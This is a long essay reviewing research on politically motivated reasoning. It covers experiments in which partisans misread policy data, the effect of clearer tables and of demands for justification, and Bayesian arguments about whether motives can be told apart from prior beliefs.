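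The causation behind this correlation could run in either direction, since people may disapprove of policies because they think the policies fail. So Liu and Ditto also had people read essays arguing that capital punishment was either moral or immoral in itself. The essays gave no information about its consequences, such as whether it deters murder, yet readers' beliefs about its drawbacks and benefits shifted to match the essay's moral position.

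This is direct evidence about a real policy, and it concerns liking for a policy more than loyalty to a party. It is less clear whether the readers wanted a particular conclusion to be true. They may have preferred their opinions to fit together, or assumed that just policies usually turn out well, which would be a poor inference but not wishful thinking. Either way, someone who becomes convinced that tariffs are fair may also start to believe they create jobs, without seeing any employment figures.

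### Choosing which alternative to imagine

In many arguments over credit, both sides agree about several real causes but disagree over which to call *the* cause. Philosophers and psychologists have found that people's choices depend partly on their judgments of right and wrong. In an example by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and when the receptionist needs to write down an important message, none is left. Both contributed equally to the shortage, but most people say that the professor caused the problem.

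One explanation is that people judge causes by imagining what would have happened otherwise, and a broken rule makes some alternatives come to mind more easily. People readily think "if only the professor hadn't taken a pen", because then the receptionist could have written down her message. She could also have done so if the assistant had been absent, but people don't think of that because the assistant did nothing unusual. The harsh judgments of Russian soldiers that Toshkov and Mazepus recorded in Poland may have a similar explanation, since an invasion breaks a rule that defending one's country does not.

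The idea that people name as the cause whatever they can most easily imagine not happening explains blame for a disliked policy better than refusal to give it credit. A voter who thinks a tax cut was reckless can easily picture the year without it, so if the deficit grows, she will name the tax cut as the cause. But if investment grows, by the same reasoning she should name the tax cut again, though a partisan would prefer to credit the oil price. So party loyalty must influence the comparison with the imagined year in some other way, perhaps by affecting what people think that year would have been like.

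Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024), in *Calculated Comparisons*, tested how much that matters. Participants read about a new virus spreading in five places. On day five, Hawaii brought in a set of measures called Policy A, and its cases began to fall at once. Oregon, California and two islands, one in Japan and one in New Zealand, did nothing. A graph showed cases continuing to rise in one of these pairs and falling without the policy in the other. Some participants read that scientists expected the virus to behave similarly within the United States, while others read that scientists expected it to behave similarly on islands. The researchers also swapped the labels, so that each pair supported the policy for some people and counted against it for others.

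Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that Policy A had caused the decline in cases in Hawaii. Among 120 college students, the average rating was 75 when the recommended comparison supported the policy and 52 when it did not. Among 120 adults with more varied politics, the averages were 75 and 40. Every version showed the same events in Hawaii and all five lines on the graph. The researchers also asked what would have happened in Hawaii without the policy. Students who thought cases would have fallen anyway had given the policy an average rating of 32, compared with 80 for the other students.

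The participants were being reasonable, because the story told them which places scientists considered comparable. A smaller study of 43 students suggests that people can choose a sensible comparison without this help. The students were told about an outbreak of insect bites in a Pennsylvania town, and they relied more on other Pennsylvania towns than on towns in Southeast Asia, although nobody had told them to. Real disputes, however, often allow several reasonable comparisons. If an American state differs from a Japanese island in wealth and from a neighbouring state in climate, someone who wants to credit the governor can compare the state with whichever place did worse.

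Amemiya and colleagues tested whether people would do so on request. Another 240 participants imagined being a politician who strongly believed either that Policy A would work or that it would not. They chose one of four graphs to show on the evening news. The graphs showed Hawaii alone, Hawaii with either pair of places, or all five places. Among students, 91 per cent chose a graph with only one pair, overwhelmingly the pair that suited their assigned side. Among the other adults, 61 per cent chose a single pair and 35 per cent showed everything, some because they objected to hiding data. Of those who chose a one-sided graph, 41 per cent of the students and 53 per cent of the other adults justified it by saying that their places were more like Hawaii, although this was not in the story.

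Participants' own views about public health mandates did not predict which graph they chose, so they were playing the role and not following their own politics. The results show that a comparison can change people's causal judgments, and that people know how to pick one to persuade others. They don't show that partisans pick comparisons this way to persuade themselves, though there are hints that they might. In the experiment where participants judged the policy, people tended to resist a comparison that went against their existing views, but students did so only when the comparison counted against the policy, and adults only when it supported the policy.

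Research on race relations offers a closer parallel. In 2006 Richard Eibach and Joyce Ehrlinger found that white Americans tended to see more progress towards racial equality than minorities did, partly because white Americans were comparing the present with the past and minorities were comparing it with full equality. Each group chose its comparison without prompting. But Eibach and Ehrlinger asked how much progress there had been, not who had caused it. The claim that loyalty affects which alternative people think of when they assign credit or blame is still mostly an extrapolation.

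### Borrowing an explanation

Most voters get their explanations of a recession from politicians and commentators, who can each point to real patterns in the same figures. In a 2020 model by the economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler, an explanation is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A person who accepts a diagram uses it to decide which correlations matter, then fills in the numbers from the actual data. A wrong diagram can therefore produce a wrong answer even if every number is correct.

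An imaginary tax credit for new factories shows how this happens. Suppose that four kinds of year are equally common.

| Tax credit in force | New factories open | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Shrinks |
| No | No | Grows |
| Yes | No | Shrinks |
| Yes | Yes | Grows |

The economy grows in half the years with the credit and half the years without it, so the credit has no effect on growth. Firms open factories only if they get the credit and the economy is already growing. The correct diagram therefore has one arrow from the credit to the factories and another from growth to the factories.

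A supporter of the credit says that it brings factories and factories bring growth. She can point out that the economy grew in every year when factories opened, and in only a third of the other years. If she trusts her diagram, she combines those figures with how often factories open:

With the credit: ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔

Without the credit: 0 × 1 + 1 × ⅓ = ⅓

She concludes that the credit doubles the chance of growth. She wrongly uses the figure of one third for years with the credit. That figure is an average over all the years without new factories, and the economy never grew in those that had the credit. According to her diagram, this doesn't matter, because the credit affects growth only through factories.

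An opponent can explain the same years differently. He says that factories and the credit affect growth separately, and he points out that the economy shrank whenever the credit was in force and no factories opened. In his diagram, the credit doesn't affect whether factories open, and they open in a quarter of all years. With the credit, he expects growth only in the years when factories open, so he puts the chance of growth at a quarter. Without the credit, he puts it somewhere between three-eighths and five-eighths, depending on what he assumes about years with factories but no credit, which never occur. He concludes that the credit is harmful, and he too quotes every figure correctly.

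Eliaz and Spiegler also assumed that people choose between such stories by a precise form of wishful thinking: they adopt the more hopeful story, the one that implies the best results if they act on it. In the example, the supporter's story implies growth in two-thirds of years with the credit, and the opponent's implies growth in at most five-eighths of years without it, so hopeful voters would side with the supporter.

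Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, tested both parts of the model using data with the same pattern as the table. They replaced the credit with a choice between blue and green, the factories with a symbol, and growth with a variable that was on or off. Participants earned a dollar if the variable was on. They chose how often to play blue, and paid a cost that rose as they moved away from playing it half the time. Since the colour did not affect the variable, the best choice was half.

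The 1,527 online participants chose blue more than half the time on average after reading the story that favoured it, and less after reading the story that favoured green. The gap between the two groups was 18 percentage points, and it was similar among 103 students at the London School of Economics, most of them postgraduates. Some participants probably did as they were told without thinking. To find them, Charles and Kendall also showed everyone the blue story next to data that lacked the pattern it described, and 47 per cent of the online participants followed it anyway. Leaving those people out made little difference to the results. Even with other data, in which blue halved the chance of success, the story that favoured blue led many people to choose it more than half the time.

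Before reading any story, only a quarter of participants chose close to half, and about twice as many leaned towards blue as towards green. People whose first choice went against the story they then read changed it by about 21 points, whichever story it was, while those who already agreed with the story changed little.

The experiments did not support the assumption that people adopt whichever story is more hopeful. Participants who read both stories made choices that fell between those of participants who read only one or the other. If they had adopted only the more hopeful story, they would have chosen as if they had read only that one. When the researchers asked how likely each story was to be true, 92 per cent gave both some chance. The experiments do support the idea that a wrong diagram misleads people about a real correlation.

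In *Causal Narratives*, an earlier version of the same paper, Kendall and Charles (2022) showed data sets to 201 people and asked them to write advice for later participants, paying them for each reader who found it helpful. With the data in the table, 37 per cent correctly advised choosing half, but 14.5 per cent wrote the false story in which the colour affects the symbol and the symbol affects the result. Only 1.5 per cent did so when the symbol was unrelated to everything else. The people who wrote the false story followed it themselves, and when they won the right to pass it on, later readers tended to follow it too.

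None of these people had any reason to prefer blue, so ordinary reasoning can produce a false causal story without a motive. A voter who credits her party's policy because it coincided with new factories may be making the same mistake as someone looking at triangles. Her politics could still affect whether she notices the mistake. If she likes the conclusion, she may stop there, while an opponent may keep looking until he finds years that contradict it, much as the threatened students did with Wason's cards.

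Nobody has tested that combination directly. Charles and Kendall used colours and symbols to keep people's existing beliefs out of the study, which also excluded their loyalties. Participants heard two conflicting explanations from strangers and gave some weight to both, whereas a voter usually knows which party each explanation comes from.

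## Experiments that change how people work through the data

Partisans who stop at the first answer they like might keep working through the data if the right answer were easier to see, or if they knew someone would ask for their reasons. Several teams have tested one or the other of these changes, mostly with versions of the four-number table that Kahan and colleagues used to present data on handgun bans.

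If partisans disagree about a table only because they find the division hard and rely on what they already thought, giving them the percentages should close most of the gap between them. If they want a particular answer badly enough to ignore the figures, much of the gap should remain after they see the percentages, and asking them for reasons might even widen it, because people who have to defend an answer may look for arguments for the one they like.

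If the gap remains when the table is easy to read, that is strong evidence of motivated reasoning, because difficulty alone can't explain it. It is harder to interpret a gap that disappears. Kunda held that people give up a conclusion they can't justify, and it is hard to justify misreading a printed percentage. An easier table may therefore remove the gap even when people have a motive to misread the data.

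### Making the answer easier to see

Children learning fractions often do better with number lines, which show a pair of numbers as a single position. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, tested whether lines would also help adults. During 2021 they gave 1,000 American online workers either the handgun problem or the skin cream problem. Some saw the usual table, while others saw two lines of equal length, one for cities with a ban and one for cities without. Green shading marked the share of cities where crime fell, and red the share where it rose. To find the group where crime rose more often, participants only had to see which line had more red.

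The lines raised the share of correct answers from 43 to 56 per cent. (The abstract's figure of 75 per cent greater accuracy is the increase in the odds of a correct answer.) They helped about as much with skin cream as with handguns. Conservatives still did relatively well when the data linked the ban with more crime, and liberals when the data linked it with less. The estimated gap was somewhat smaller with the lines than with the table, but the difference could easily be chance.

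A score of 56 per cent is poor when guessing would score about 50. Either the lines were harder to read than they look, or many participants, who earned a dollar for about ten minutes' work, didn't look closely. The experiment therefore can't show what partisans do when nearly everyone can see the answer.

Yu and Opfer had also asked people beforehand what effect they expected the ban or the cream to have. Numerate participants did better than less numerate ones when the data matched their expectations, and worse when the data didn't. This pattern was about as strong with the lines as with the table, and it also appeared for the skin cream. Most people had an opinion about the cream, and 57 per cent leaned towards thinking it would make a rash worse. Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and they suggest the pattern may reflect over-confidence among people who are good with numbers.

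Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave people more help in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*. In two experiments, each with about 1,000 non-Muslim UK residents, participants used invented data to judge whether generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms in German towns raise or lower support for Islamic extremism. In one version of the data, support rose in 181 of 242 towns with generous rules (75 per cent) and in 87 of 104 towns with unchanged rules (84 per cent). The other version swapped the column headings.

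Participants also completed a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers deference to authority, conservatism and attachment to tradition. The main analyses used only the roughly 320 people in each experiment who scored well above or well below average. High scorers should find it easier to believe that prayer rooms encourage extremism, and low scorers should find it easier to believe that the rooms don't.

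Everyone tried the same problem twice. On the second attempt, people in one experiment also saw a paragraph that worked through the calculation, while people in the other saw percentages printed beside the counts. The table gives the percentage who read the prayer-room data correctly. The second-attempt figures for the worked-calculation experiment were calculated from the published averages for the two attempts.

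| | Before the calculation | After | Before the percentages | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers, data show less extremism (welcome) | 71 | 75 | 66 | 87 |
| Low scorers, data show more extremism (unwelcome) | 52 | 61 | 47 | 74 |
| High scorers, data show more extremism (welcome) | 54 | 56 | 64 | 64 |
| High scorers, data show less extremism (unwelcome) | 31 | 47 | 31 | 62 |

The percentages cut the accuracy gap between welcome and unwelcome results from 26 points to 8, averaged over high and low scorers. High scorers who faced an unwelcome result doubled their accuracy and did as well as those who faced a welcome one. Low scorers improved on both versions, but a 13-point gap remained between the two.

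By the same measure, the worked calculation reduced the gap from 21 points to 11, which is more than the slight reduction Gustafsson and colleagues describe. Each figure in the table comes from only about 40 people, so the experiments are too small to show exactly how much either kind of help reduced the bias. The worked calculation also contained the percentages, but people had to read a paragraph to find them, and the researchers suspect that many didn't read it.

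Neither experiment included a group that tried the problem twice without help. People may do better on a second attempt anyway, and everyone took a numeracy test between the two attempts. Seeing the same problem again with new figures may also suggest to participants that their first answer needs checking.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Baker and colleagues, who found that easy tables did not narrow the partisan gap. Gustafsson and colleagues reply that people still had to work out the proportions, though the shortcuts mostly gave the right answer on those tables too. The results may also differ because Baker's participants saw each problem only once and nothing prompted them to reconsider.

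A similar aid worked in a study by Nathan Dieckmann and others, which Gustafsson and colleagues describe. Participants read a forecast that a law allowing people to carry concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Supporters of gun rights tended to think the higher numbers were likelier, while people with less favourable views of guns tended to think the lower ones were. The difference shrank substantially when a graphic showed that the middle of the range was most likely. Without the graphic, people could only guess which numbers were likelier, so they may have disagreed without misreading anything.

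### Hurrying people, or sending them to do research

Another approach is to give people less time. Hurrying partisans should narrow the gap between them if they need time to reason their way around unwelcome figures, but widen it if they go by their first feeling. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2024), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, tested both ideas on about 1,200 Swedes, asking half of them to answer within 45 seconds. The problems concerned refugees and crime, gender quotas and company performance, and a skin lotion.

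People who thought of themselves more as Swedes than as world citizens were 14 percentage points less likely than the others to see that crime had fallen in places that took in refugees. People who put equality before free choice in the labour market were 13 points less likely than the others to see that companies with quotas had done worse. Both groups did as well as the others on the skin lotion data.

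The hurried group took a median of 32 seconds per problem, against 56 for the others, and made more mistakes on both political problems, but the gaps didn't change significantly. More numerate people showed a smaller gap on refugees but a larger one on quotas, so neither theory fits both topics. Strömbäck and colleagues used only one version of each problem, which makes it harder to rule out other differences between the groups than in experiments that switch the outcome.

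Connor and colleagues had each participant spend ten minutes researching the general topic, either medical treatments or immigration policy, before seeing the table. Some used any method they liked, such as a search engine, and the rest used rbutr, a website that pairs articles with others that rebut them. The immigration problem then asked whether a stricter entry policy had made recent immigrants more or less radical.

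Only 43 per cent of participants read their table correctly, and the choice of research method made no significant difference. People with egalitarian or collectivist views were less likely to answer correctly when the stricter policy had reduced radicalisation, and people with the opposite views were more likely to.

Since everyone did some research, the experiment can't show whether research helped. Connor and colleagues point out that accuracy was about the same as in Kahan's American study, where nobody did any research, but the two samples came from different countries. They planned to recruit 1,600 people but could afford only 746, at least 68 per cent of them British. Some participants reported that rbutr was hard to use or broke down, and the researchers couldn't tell how many had trouble with it.

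Even without these problems, ten minutes of reading about immigration may not be the kind of help people need. It doesn't teach them to compare rates, and it could give partisans new reasons to expect the answer they already favoured.

### Choosing between interpretations

In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, Ballarini and Sloman prompted people to think about the method. Before answering, students assigned to give reasons chose the best interpretation of the data from a list instead of writing their own. For tables, the list contained the two common shortcuts and the correct comparison of rates, so students who hadn't thought of comparing rates could see it there.

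The published paper reports 76 students, more than the 66 mentioned in the dispute over replication, and uses 55 of them in its main analysis. Highly numerate students answered 68 per cent of problems correctly with the list and 43 per cent without it. Less numerate students did worse with the list, answering 13 per cent correctly compared with 28 per cent without it. They may not have recognised the right method when they saw it.

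The gap between welcome and unwelcome results shrank from 25 points to 3 among the more numerate students and from 26 to 11 among the rest. The improvement among the more numerate suggests that they could compare rates all along but hadn't seen the need. The narrower gap among the less numerate is much less informative, because a gap can't be large when hardly anyone answers correctly.

About a third of the numerate students who saw the list reported suspicions about the study, such as that it was testing their biases. They may have tried harder to look impartial, although to do so they still had to know which interpretation was correct.

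Ballarini and Sloman dropped the scatterplots from their analysis, though these may be the study's best evidence on difficulty. A scatterplot shows each case as a dot, so students only had to see whether the dots tended to rise or fall, without being distracted by a few extreme ones. Although both topics were political, students were right 95 per cent of the time about stop-and-frisk policing and crime, and 91 per cent of the time about undocumented immigrants and violent crime.

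### When politicians have to justify themselves

Tetlock's experiments showed that having to justify a judgment often makes people more careful. Politicians have to justify their judgments all the time. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested whether doing so makes them fairer, using 889 of Denmark's 2,445 city councillors and a representative sample of 2,109 members of the Danish public.

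Participants saw a table counting the satisfied and dissatisfied users of two suppliers of care for the elderly, and said which supplier performed better. The counts worked out to 83 per cent satisfied for one supplier and 75 per cent for the other, but the table did not show the percentages. Danish parties have argued for decades about whether private companies should provide such services. Some participants were told that one supplier was municipal and the other private. Others saw them labelled only as supplier A and supplier B, and these participants' views on privatisation made no difference to their answers.

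Some of those who saw the real labels also learned in advance that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed with them. The table shows the estimated percentage of correct answers when the figures clashed most with people's views on privatisation and when they fitted those views best.

| | Most unwelcome figures | Most welcome figures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
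| Public, no justification | 32 | 83 | 51 |
| Public, justification | 47 | 81 | 34 |
| Councillors, no justification | 57 | 92 | 35 |
| Councillors, justification | 44 | 98 | 54 |

Having to justify their answers made councillors rely more on their attitudes and the public rely less on theirs, though the evidence for the public is weak. The reduction among the public was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.09), and it weakened further when the researchers included people who had failed an attention check. The increase among councillors was significant, though not by much, and so was the difference between the two groups.

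Inattention doesn't explain why councillors became more biased. In a separate experiment on two schools, with 718 councillors and 1,063 members of the public, participants clicked on boxes to reveal how each school had performed. Having to justify their choice raised the time councillors spent looking at the information from 24 seconds to 29, and the public's from 14 to 17. If the councillors who judged elder care also looked longer, the extra time didn't make them more accurate about unwelcome figures.

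In a summary for general readers, Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn on the job to treat a request for reasons as a cue to defend themselves, because voters and rivals punish those who change position as "flip-floppers". Another possible explanation is that people who enter politics already respond this way. The evidence against this is that, among members of the public, bias fell most in those who were most interested in politics.

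The researchers also found that justification significantly increased bias among councillors with at least five years in office, but not among those elected a year earlier. This is weak support for their explanation, because the estimate for newcomers was in the same direction and the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error.

In their written arguments, experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when these suited them, and more often turned to other considerations, such as fairness or staff training, when they didn't. Changing their standard to suit the result looks like motivated reasoning, but the question was which supplier "performs best", and a councillor may reasonably think that user satisfaction is only part of good care. Asking for an argument probably encouraged councillors to answer that broader question rather than just compare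 satisfaction.

Christensen and Moynihan describe another Danish study, from 2018, in which politicians changed their standards in a similar way. Left-leaning politicians generally put pupils' well-being ahead of academic results, but reversed that order when they learned that public schools had done better academically than private ones.

More evidence doesn't necessarily help either. In experiments with 954 Danish local politicians, reported in *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017), more evidence made the politicians rely more on their earlier beliefs, according to Quartz's *Researchers have shown that politicians don’t let facts get in the way*. The researchers had expected the politicians to give way once there was enough evidence against them. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two of the researchers, Dahlmann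 and Petersen, still think that evidence changes politicians' minds eventually, because few can stay credible while denying unambiguous evidence for years.

### What the gap owes to difficulty

Difficulty clearly matters. British participants who saw the percentages, and students who saw a scatterplot, mostly read political data correctly. If they had been ticking whatever answer their side would like, clearer figures shouldn't have made much difference. But difficulty alone doesn't make people's mistakes favour their own politics. They must also hope for or expect a particular result, and an easier table reduces the influence of both.

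The councillors' results are harder to explain if difficulty is the main cause. Asking them for an argument did not change the arithmetic, yet they did worse on unwelcome figures and, if anything, slightly better on welcome ones. Either a wish to defend a public position or a tendency to answer a broader question than the researchers intended would explain this.

Printing the satisfaction rates in the councillors' table would help to separate these explanations from errors in arithmetic. If councillors who could see 83 and 75 per cent side by side still chose the supplier with the lower rate, such errors would be very unlikely to be the reason. Asking them separately which supplier had the higher share of satisfied users would then show whether they had misread the figures or had understood them and judged the suppliers on something else.

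## Tests that separate motive from prior belief

Clearer tables can show how much of a partisan gap comes from difficult arithmetic, but not whether the rest comes from people's preferences or their prior beliefs. Critics have raised this problem with the standard experiments since at least Koehler's work in 1993. Several researchers have responded by testing for effects that preferences could produce but prior beliefs alone could not.

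### An unwelcome result is usually a surprising one

An outcome-switching experiment randomly assigns people to one of two versions of a study that differ only in the result, so if supporters and opponents of a policy treat the versions differently, the result must be the reason. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, accept this but deny that it reveals a motive. Random assignment isolates a motive only if switching the result affects people's reasoning in no other way, a condition statisticians call excludability. Changing "crime fell" to "crime rose" makes a table less welcome to a supporter of handgun bans, but also less plausible to her. They raise the same objection to experiments that attach a party's name to a statement, since the name may change how much reason a reader has to trust the statement.

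How plausible people find new information affects their reasoning even when they have no side to favour. *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), by the same three researchers, cites several non-political experiments in which people's beliefs about a subject affected how they reasoned about new information on it.

A 2013 study by Kahan shows how hard it is to separate motive from prior belief. Americans took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and read that it measured open-minded and reflective thinking. Some then read that people who accept climate change tend to score higher than sceptics, and others read the reverse. Participants on the left rated the test as more valid when they read that accepters scored higher, and participants on the right did so when they read that sceptics scored higher. The difference was largest among people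 who had scored well themselves. Because the test was the same throughout, each side may have been defending its reputation, but the result doesn't establish that motive.

A large partisan gap in confidence in a test can appear even when neither side is swayed by what it wants to be true. Suppose a left-wing participant with no pride at stake is 90 per cent sure that open-minded people are more likely to accept climate change, and 50 per cent confident that a test of open-mindedness works. If the test works, she should expect a 90 per cent chance that people who accept climate change will outscore sceptics. If it measures nothing, either group is equally likely to score higher. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the test should rise to 64 per cent if she learns that the sceptics scored lower, and fall to 17 per cent if she learns that they scored higher. A right-wing participant with the opposite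 belief should do the reverse.

Druckman and McGrath make a parallel argument about climate change, that people may simply disagree about which information is credible. They conclude that directional motives are difficult to identify, not that they are rare. Whether distrust or a motive is responsible matters to anyone trying to persuade. A reader who distrusts climate scientists may listen to a farmer she trusts, but a new messenger may not help if she dislikes the conclusion itself.

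In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan identifies political bias by what determines a person's likelihood ratio, the weight she gives to new evidence under Bayes' rule. For an unbiased reasoner, it is whatever criteria lead towards the truth. Under confirmation bias, it is what she already believed about the facts, and under politically motivated reasoning, it is her political outlook. Kahan also describes a "spurious" confirmation bias, in which outlook determines both the earlier belief and the weight, so the belief only seems to affect the weight. Writing for his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, he argued that an account of politically motivated reasoning should come with a valid way to measure it. His method is to keep the evidence the same, change what it means for the person's group, and see whether she weighs it differently.

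The reflection-test study follows that design exactly, yet the left-wing participant above would fail it even if she had no motive. Kahan could reply that her politics produced her conviction about open-minded people. Perhaps they did, but she may have formed that conviction years earlier, and the experiment tested only how she treated new evidence.

Ditto (2019) defended a meta-analysis of experiments on partisan bias by arguing that his team had chosen the studies least open to a Bayesian explanation, and that most scientists and laypeople regard those studies as demonstrations of bias. Choosing the studies that way was a sensible precaution. The appeal to common opinion is less persuasive, because psychologists were just as sure that the death penalty results of 1979 showed irrational thinking until Jern and colleagues showed how rational people could produce them.

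### When a wish looks exactly like a belief

The political scientist Andrew Little proved that the problem extends beyond particular study designs. In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, he considers people who want to be accurate and also want certain things to be true. Each has what he calls a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unbiased person with different prior beliefs who would end up with the same beliefs whatever evidence the two saw.

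To see why, take a policy that either works or doesn't. Let p be the probability that it works according to a person's evidence, and q the probability she ends up believing. She gets some satisfaction, v, from believing in the policy, but pays a cost for straying from the evidence. Bronnikov (2025), in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, builds on Little's framework and measures this cost by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when q equals p and grows as they separate. With only two possibilities, she chooses the q that maximises

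v × q − [q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q / (1 − q) = eᵛ × p / (1 − p)

So she multiplies the odds that the evidence supports by a fixed number, which is about 3 if v is 1.1.

Suppose Nora's evidence would justify 50 per cent confidence that a tax cut raised growth, but she wants it to be true and gives that conclusion three times the odds it deserves. Paul doesn't care either way, but what he has read leads him to put the chance at 75 per cent. Then a new report comes out. The table shows what each of them should think if the report is half as likely when the tax cut worked as when it didn't, and if it is four times as likely.

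| | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Odds from the evidence, before the report | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Extra weight from the wish | 3 | None |
| Stated belief before the report | 75% | 75% |
| Stated belief after the unfavourable report | 1/2 × 3 = 3 to 2, or 60% | 3 × 1/2 = 3 to 2, or 60% |
| Stated belief after the favourable report | 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, or 92% | 3 × 4 = 12 to 1, or 92% |

Nora applies her wish last and Paul has his 3 from the start, but the product is the same, and it would be the same for any other report or series of reports. A researcher therefore can't tell the two apart by watching how they respond to evidence. Adjusting for prior beliefs, as Stagnaro and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because the 75 per cent that Nora would state beforehand already includes the effect of her wish.

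Jern and colleagues showed that an unbiased person could have responded as the participants did, but this is not evidence that the participants had no motive.

All of this assumes that the wish attaches a fixed weight to a conclusion, whatever evidence arrives. Bronnikov points out that people who care about their own level of confidence, and not only about what is true, can respond in ways that no unbiased person would. If Nora refused to let her confidence fall below 75 per cent, favourable reports would raise it and unfavourable ones would leave it unchanged, which no prior belief can justify. A researcher who knows how much each report ought to count can also detect motive in someone who accepts welcome reports and dismisses unwelcome ones.

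Bronnikov's model also suggests a way to tell Nora from Paul even if her weight is fixed. If Nora knows that her wish colours her beliefs, she will look at a precise report only if it is useful enough to make up for the threat to a belief she enjoys. Paul would look at any free report. But if Nora is unaware of her wish, she will look as readily as Paul does. Bronnikov offers these predictions as hypotheses for future experiments.

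### Signals of known strength

Disagreements about credibility are easier to deal with, because a researcher can tell participants how reliable the evidence is. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, built a learning game about political facts to measure every input to Bayes' rule. He concluded that people learn as "cautious Bayesians", who update their beliefs in the right direction but by less than the rule requires.

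Tappin and colleagues adapted the game in *Bayesian or biased?*. They showed 501 American online workers 16 statements taken from fact-checking websites and similar sources, half of them favourable to each party, and half of each set true. One was that unemployment under Trump had fallen to a 17-year low. Participants rated the chance that each statement was true and then saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times out of three. Later they rated the statement again. Someone who began at 60 per cent and saw TRUE should finish at 75:

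(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 0.75

The researchers tested whether analytic thinkers, as measured by a seven-question version of the reflection test, are more partisan in how they learn. High scorers came closer than low scorers to the Bayesian answer on both welcome and unwelcome signals. Low scorers changed their beliefs too little when a signal suited their party and too much when it didn't. High scorers therefore changed their beliefs more than low scorers after welcome signals and less after unwelcome ones, which can look like partisan bias. A second study, which measured how informative people thought the signals were, led to the same conclusion.

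That counts against the idea behind motivated numeracy, that skill makes people more partisan. It is much weaker evidence about motives in general, because each person's benchmark starts from the belief they stated, and Nora would match hers perfectly. A bare TRUE or FALSE is also very different from a newspaper story. Tappin and colleagues accept that this limits the comparison with earlier work, which mostly used verbal arguments.

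There was good reason to measure beliefs instead of opinions about the evidence. In Kunda's caffeine study, the women who drank a lot of coffee doubted the article but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk of the disease. Their doubts alone would have suggested that they had learned little.

People can also learn for themselves how reliable a source is. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly received messages from sources in their own party or the other one, with feedback that let them work out which sources to trust. They favoured their own side at first but came to trust accurate sources from either party, although they learned less well when reliability was more uncertain. This fits Druckman and McGrath's view that people use party as a first guess about credibility and correct it when they can. Voters seldom get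 such prompt feedback on whether a claim about the economy was right, so their first guess may last for years.

### Messages that should teach nothing

In experiments with informative signals, a modest tilt towards good news is hard to detect because people tend to change their beliefs too little in response to any evidence. Thaler, an economist, lists three studies that found people learn more from good news than from bad, and five that did not.

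Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, therefore removed the information altogether. Suppose the question is how much violent crime a country had after taking in refugees. The participant first gives a number that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. A computer then randomly picks either True News, which always sends a true message, or Fake News, which always sends a false one. She receives the message, for example that the answer is higher than her number, and estimates the chance that it came from True News.

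True News would send the message "higher" if the answer were above her number, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below. She chose her number so that she considers those equally likely. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/2 divided by 1/2, which is 1, and the message gives her no evidence about its source. If she trusts "higher" more than "lower", the reason can't be that she expected a higher answer, because her number already accounts for that expectation.

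About 1,000 American online workers answered questions on nine political topics. On average, they thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to have come from True News than one that didn't (standard error 0.6 points). The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. On three neutral topics, trust fell between the levels for welcome and unwelcome political messages, which suggests that people trusted welcome messages too much and unwelcome ones too little. Thaler preregistered a replication, ran it on new participants a year later, and got the same results.

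Participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that would have corrected them, but only on topics where Thaler expected them to have a motive. Although the messages were uninformative, people who revised their answers were more likely to move away from the population's average than towards it.

Nora would pass this test because her wish has already shifted the number she gives, so she has no more reason than Paul to think the truth lies on one side of it. The 9-point gap therefore shows a motive that does more than add a fixed weight to a conclusion. In Thaler's account, news reminds people of what they would like to believe, and they treat the reminder as extra evidence.

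The test's weak point is the number each participant typed, which has to be the midpoint of her beliefs. If her real belief was a little more partisan than that number, she would be right to think a welcome message more likely to be true. With the two sources equally likely, participants would produce the whole 9-point gap if they privately gave a 54.5 per cent chance to their own party's side of the number. Someone who types her best guess instead of the midpoint could easily make an error of that size. Thaler looked at people whose beliefs were lopsided in this way and found that they didn't account for the result. It also doesn't matter if some participants thought that Fake News sent messages at random, since an unbiased person would still learn nothing from the message.

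Thaler has also used the method to find out which questions trigger motivated reasoning. The title of *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) indicates that an answer being good news isn't enough to trigger it. A party's stake in an answer therefore seems to matter more than a general preference for good news.

### Reversing the order

Unbiased people should reach the same conclusion whatever order they receive their evidence in, because Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios, and the order of multiplication does not change the product. This is true even when one fact changes the meaning of another. Suppose a reason for supporting a ballot measure is conclusive if a voter's own party backs the measure and worthless otherwise. The voter starts out 50 per cent confident that she should support it. If she first hears that her party backs it, she stays at 50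 per cent, then goes to 100 on hearing the reason. If she hears the reason first, she goes to 75, since it has an even chance of being conclusive, and then to 100 when she learns that her party backs the measure.

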